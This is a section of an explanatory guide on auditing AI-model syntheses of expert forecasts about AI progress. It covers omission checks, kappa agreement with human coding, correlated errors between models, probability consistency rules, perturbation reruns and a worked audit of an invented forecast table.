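### Looking for missing forecasts

An audit of records can't reveal a forecast that the model left out, which is a serious limitation because omissions are common. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract the results of clinical trials. Missing values made up 73% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model, and invented values 4% to 10%. People had already chosen the trials, so the study didn't test whether a model would have found them all.

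To test for omissions, someone has to list forecasts by hand before looking at the model's table. They could read a few sources in full and write down every forecast, including those in footnotes. They should find these sources without relying on the model's search, for example by asking a specialist, or the list will probably have the same gaps as the table. If the list has 20 forecasts and the table contains 16 of them, the model has found about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%.

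### Comparing the model's coding with a person's

If the synthesis counts experts' reasons, a person should code a random sample of the rationales without seeing the model's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, then corrects the agreement rate for chance. Here is an invented sample of 100 rationales, coded for whether the expert worries about chip supply:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
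|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Person: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 rationales. The person answers "yes" 25% of the time and the model 20%, so by chance they would both answer "yes" on 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and both answer "no" on 60% (0.75 × 0.80). Chance agreement is therefore 65%:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The user also needs the totals. Here the model found 20 experts who worry about chips and the person found 25, so the model undercounted.

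No kappa value is generally agreed to be good enough. A better standard is how well two people agree on the same texts. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used a similar standard in a study of diabetes care. They accepted a method that used a model if its results differed from manual ones about as much as two researchers' results would differ from each other.

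When agreement is poor, the category definitions may be at fault. *An AI‑powered research assistant in the lab* (Carmona‑Díaz, Jiménez‑Leal and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the categories and examining the disagreements before applying the categories to the whole dataset. If the definitions change, the next test needs a fresh sample, because the new definitions were written to fit the old one.

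Models can also agree well overall but poorly on the hardest texts. Kucuk and colleagues found that the three models they used agreed well on quotations in the two most common categories, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On hedged or ambiguous quotations, the score was only 0.14. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because such scores fall when the texts differ less from one another. The low score is still a warning for anyone coding forecasts, because experts often hedge.

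The instructions can inflate agreement too. In the same study, agreement was 0.81 with an early version of the instructions and 0.76 with the final one. The early figure was higher partly because the models gave 99% of quotations the exact middle score of a category. Some early instructions also named the most common category as the default, and removing such hints lowered agreement by about 0.04. Instructions for coding AI forecasts therefore shouldn't mention how common the user expects each reason to be.

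### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

It is much cheaper to have a second model check the first than to have a person do it, but the two often fail on the same items. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, had two models fill in 384 fields from eight papers on knee surgery:

| | Gemini 3 Pro fully correct | Gemini 3 Pro not fully correct |
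|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 fully correct | 315 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 not fully correct | 11 | 45 |

If the models' failures had been unrelated, both would have fallen short on eight or nine fields, not 45. Gemini was fully correct on only 11 of the 56 fields where GPT-5.2 was not. (The paper's abstract gives 95% as the share of fields that at least one model got fully right. The counts in its own results table give 339 of 384, or 88%.)

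Agreement between the two models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. They gave the same answer on 342 fields, and about 92% of those answers were fully correct, compared with 85% of all GPT-5.2's answers. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports a similar figure, 94%, for answers on which an older pair of models agreed. It also reports that using two models cut the rate of invented content from about 2.5% to 0.25%. A second model is therefore a good check for invented content but a poor one for omissions and misreadings. It probably catches inventions because two models rarely invent the same thing.

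Adding more models to the check doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

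Agreement among one model's repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting 568 Metaculus questions. By the formula for correlated sources, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation somewhat overstates how far the models share mistakes, because two forecasters who both give 60% will have the same error whatever the outcome, even if 60% was the right forecast.

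### Probabilities that contradict one another

Some errors are visible without any source or outcome, because the probabilities can't all be right:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its negation must add up to 100% | If an AI has a 30% chance of passing a test by 2030, it has a 70% chance of not passing |
| A later deadline can't have a lower probability | The chance by 2035 must be at least the chance by 2030 |
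| Two events together can't be likelier than either one | The chance of AGI and a recession can't exceed the chance of AGI |
| Conditional probabilities must multiply correctly | A 40% chance of AGI and a 50% chance of a treaty if AGI exists give a 20% chance of both |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed testing models' forecasts with rules like these. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the idea to ten rules and asked models about each related event separately. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation rule more than half the time.

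They also tested whether inconsistent models were less accurate. In this table, 1 would mean that more inconsistency always goes with a proportionally worse Brier score, and 0 that the two are unrelated:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
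| Error rate on college exam questions, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

All ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. (The figures for all ten were higher under a second measure of violations, at 0.85 and 0.66.) The conditional rule did much better on both sets of questions, although the best of ten rules will look good partly by luck. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of models, and they note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

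Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Someone who answers 50% to every question always satisfies the negation rule. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for probabilities about the next day's change in a share price. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone betting against the probabilities could guarantee. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of price change, but 81.67% to the combined range instead of their sum, 78.33%. Betting on the two separate ranges and against the combined one would have made about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the price did.

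The more consistent models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy. The prices may also have been in some of the models' training data.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked one of the models about all 14 events in a single query, its inconsistency almost disappeared. A table of probabilities that a model produces in a single response may therefore look consistent even if its answers to separate queries would not be. To test a model's own forecasts properly, the user has to ask about each event in a new session.

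This may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of an event. How consistent a model is also depends on the rule being tested. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five recent models never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. But an event's probability should also keep moving in one direction as its cause gets stronger, and all five models broke this rule in 28% to 33% of cases.

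In a synthesis, these rules apply only to forecasts from the same source. If one panel gives an event a 30% chance by 2030 and another gives it 25% by 2035, the panels disagree, but nobody has made an error. Medians can break a rule even when every forecaster follows it. Suppose three people assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the second 20%, 50% and 30%, and the third 30%, 20% and 50%. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. Sometimes the source itself is inconsistent, as the researcher survey seems to be about tasks and occupations.

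### Rerunning with small changes

A reliable synthesis shouldn't depend on details unrelated to the evidence, such as the order of the sources. Before testing this by reordering them, the user should run the same request several times to see how much the result varies. In the study by Oami and colleagues, the models gave matching output across three sessions for only 45% to 66% of trial results. If answers vary that much when the request stays the same, a different answer after reordering would mean little.

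The user then changes one thing at a time, starting with the order of the sources. The evidence on order is mixed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) finds that summaries of several news articles were closest to the article the model was given first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) finds no consistent effect of order when two models summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. Order may matter more when there are only a few long sources, as is usual with AI forecasts.

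Replacing authors' names with letters shows whether the model gives famous people extra weight. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cites Germani and Spitale's finding that information about a text's source biases models' output, though their work wasn't about forecasts. A change in the synthesis isn't always a sign of bias, because if the model knows that a forecaster has an excellent record, removing the name also removes useful information.

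Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions and described the same probabilities either as gains or as losses. The change in wording altered the kind of recommendation in 22% of cases for the most stable model, 33% for GPT-5 and 63% for the least stable. For a forecast, the equivalent test is to ask for the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and, separately, for the chance that it doesn't. The two answers must add up to 100%, which makes this a cleaner test than a loose paraphrase, whose meaning may differ slightly.

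Irrelevant remarks can affect a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their questions, and most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less consistent. Two of the notes with the largest effects were an expression of optimism and a layperson's guess of 70%. Users should therefore leave their own views on AGI out of the request, and can add them in one run to test whether the model's probabilities change.

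The last change is to use another model. The user should investigate any difference between the two models' results, but agreement doesn't show that the results are right, because they may share an error. None of these reruns can reveal a mistake that appears in every version. For example, a model that reads LEAP's 23% as a probability will do so whatever the order of the sources.

### Comparing the synthesis with a plain median

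The user should also compare the model's combined estimate with the median of the same forecasts, which is useful even before any question resolves. If the median is 20% and the model's estimate is 35%, there should be a good reason for the difference, such as a forecast that relies on outdated data. If there is none, the median is the safer choice.

The median of people's forecasts is also a hard standard for a model's own forecast to meet. On the 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the Metaculus community median had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The people had an advantage in this comparison because they could update their forecasts as news came in.

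To find out which number is more accurate, the user has to save both on the day they are produced, together with the records, the instructions and the exact model version. The comparison can take hundreds of resolved questions. The user can't recreate the numbers later, because developers retire models and a newer one may have the outcome in its training data, which would be leakage. The tests that Ding analysed had no record of the exact model versions, so Ding had to rerun part of the comparison. The saved synthesis also needs probabilities and dates, since nobody can score a sentence such as "experts increasingly expect AGI soon".

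### A worked audit

Suppose a model has collected five forecasts of when an AI will complete a month-long software project without help. The sources are invented, and two of the records are wrong:

| Row | Source | Deadline | Probability | Saved passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Panel of economists | End of 2030 | 20% | "The median panelist gave 20% by the end of 2030" |
| 2 | Survey of engineers | End of 2030 | 35% | "35% of engineers expect this by the end of 2030" |
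| 3 | Essay by Mei | End of 2030 | 30% | "I'd say 30% by the end of 2030" |
| 4 | Essay by Mei | End of 2035 | 25% | "25% by the end of 2035" |
| 5 | Prediction market | End of 2030 | 10% | "Yes by the end of 2030: 10%" |

The model concludes from these that the chance is about 30% by 2030 and that forecasters expect little change in the following five years.

Code confirms that all five passages appear in the sources. The user then compares each record with its saved passage and finds an error in row 2, where 35% is a share of engineers, not a probability. The survey may not have collected probabilities, so the user has to remove the row. Row 4 matches its passage and looks correct.

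The table includes all three forecasts that the user had listed by hand. This is reassuring but proves little, since a model that misses 60% of forecasts would still find all three about 6% of the time.

The model also coded whether each of the four sources mentions unreliable AI as an obstacle. The user coded two of them as mentioning it and the model coded only one of those two, which gives a kappa of 0.5. If the model had coded the other one the same way as the user, kappa would have been 1. The sample is far too small for kappa to be useful, so it is better to read all four rationales.

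The consistency check finds the other error. Mei can't think the project is less likely to have happened by 2035 than by 2030, so the user opens her essay and finds the full sentence: "The chance that we're still waiting is 25% by the end of 2035." The model had saved only the end of the sentence, and her probability that the project will have happened by then is actually 75%. The user would have found this earlier by reading the essay instead of the saved passage. The consistency check couldn't have caught the error in row 2, because the engineers' survey gave only one number.

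Before correcting the table, the user had also rerun the synthesis with the rows reversed, with the names removed, with the question reworded and with another model. The results were all between 28% and 31%, but they were wrong because every rerun used the same faulty table.

The four original forecasts for 2030 have a median of 25%, which falls to 20% without row 2. The corrected synthesis therefore gives a median of 20% by 2030, with forecasts from 10% to 30%, and lists 75% as the only forecast for 2035. The model concluded that little would change after 2030, but Mei, the only source for that period, expects the opposite.

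The user saves the original 30% and the corrected 20% with the date. If no AI has completed such a project by the end of 2030, the squared errors of the two forecasts will be 0.09 and 0.04. If one has, they will be 0.49 and 0.64, and the faulty synthesis will have the better score.
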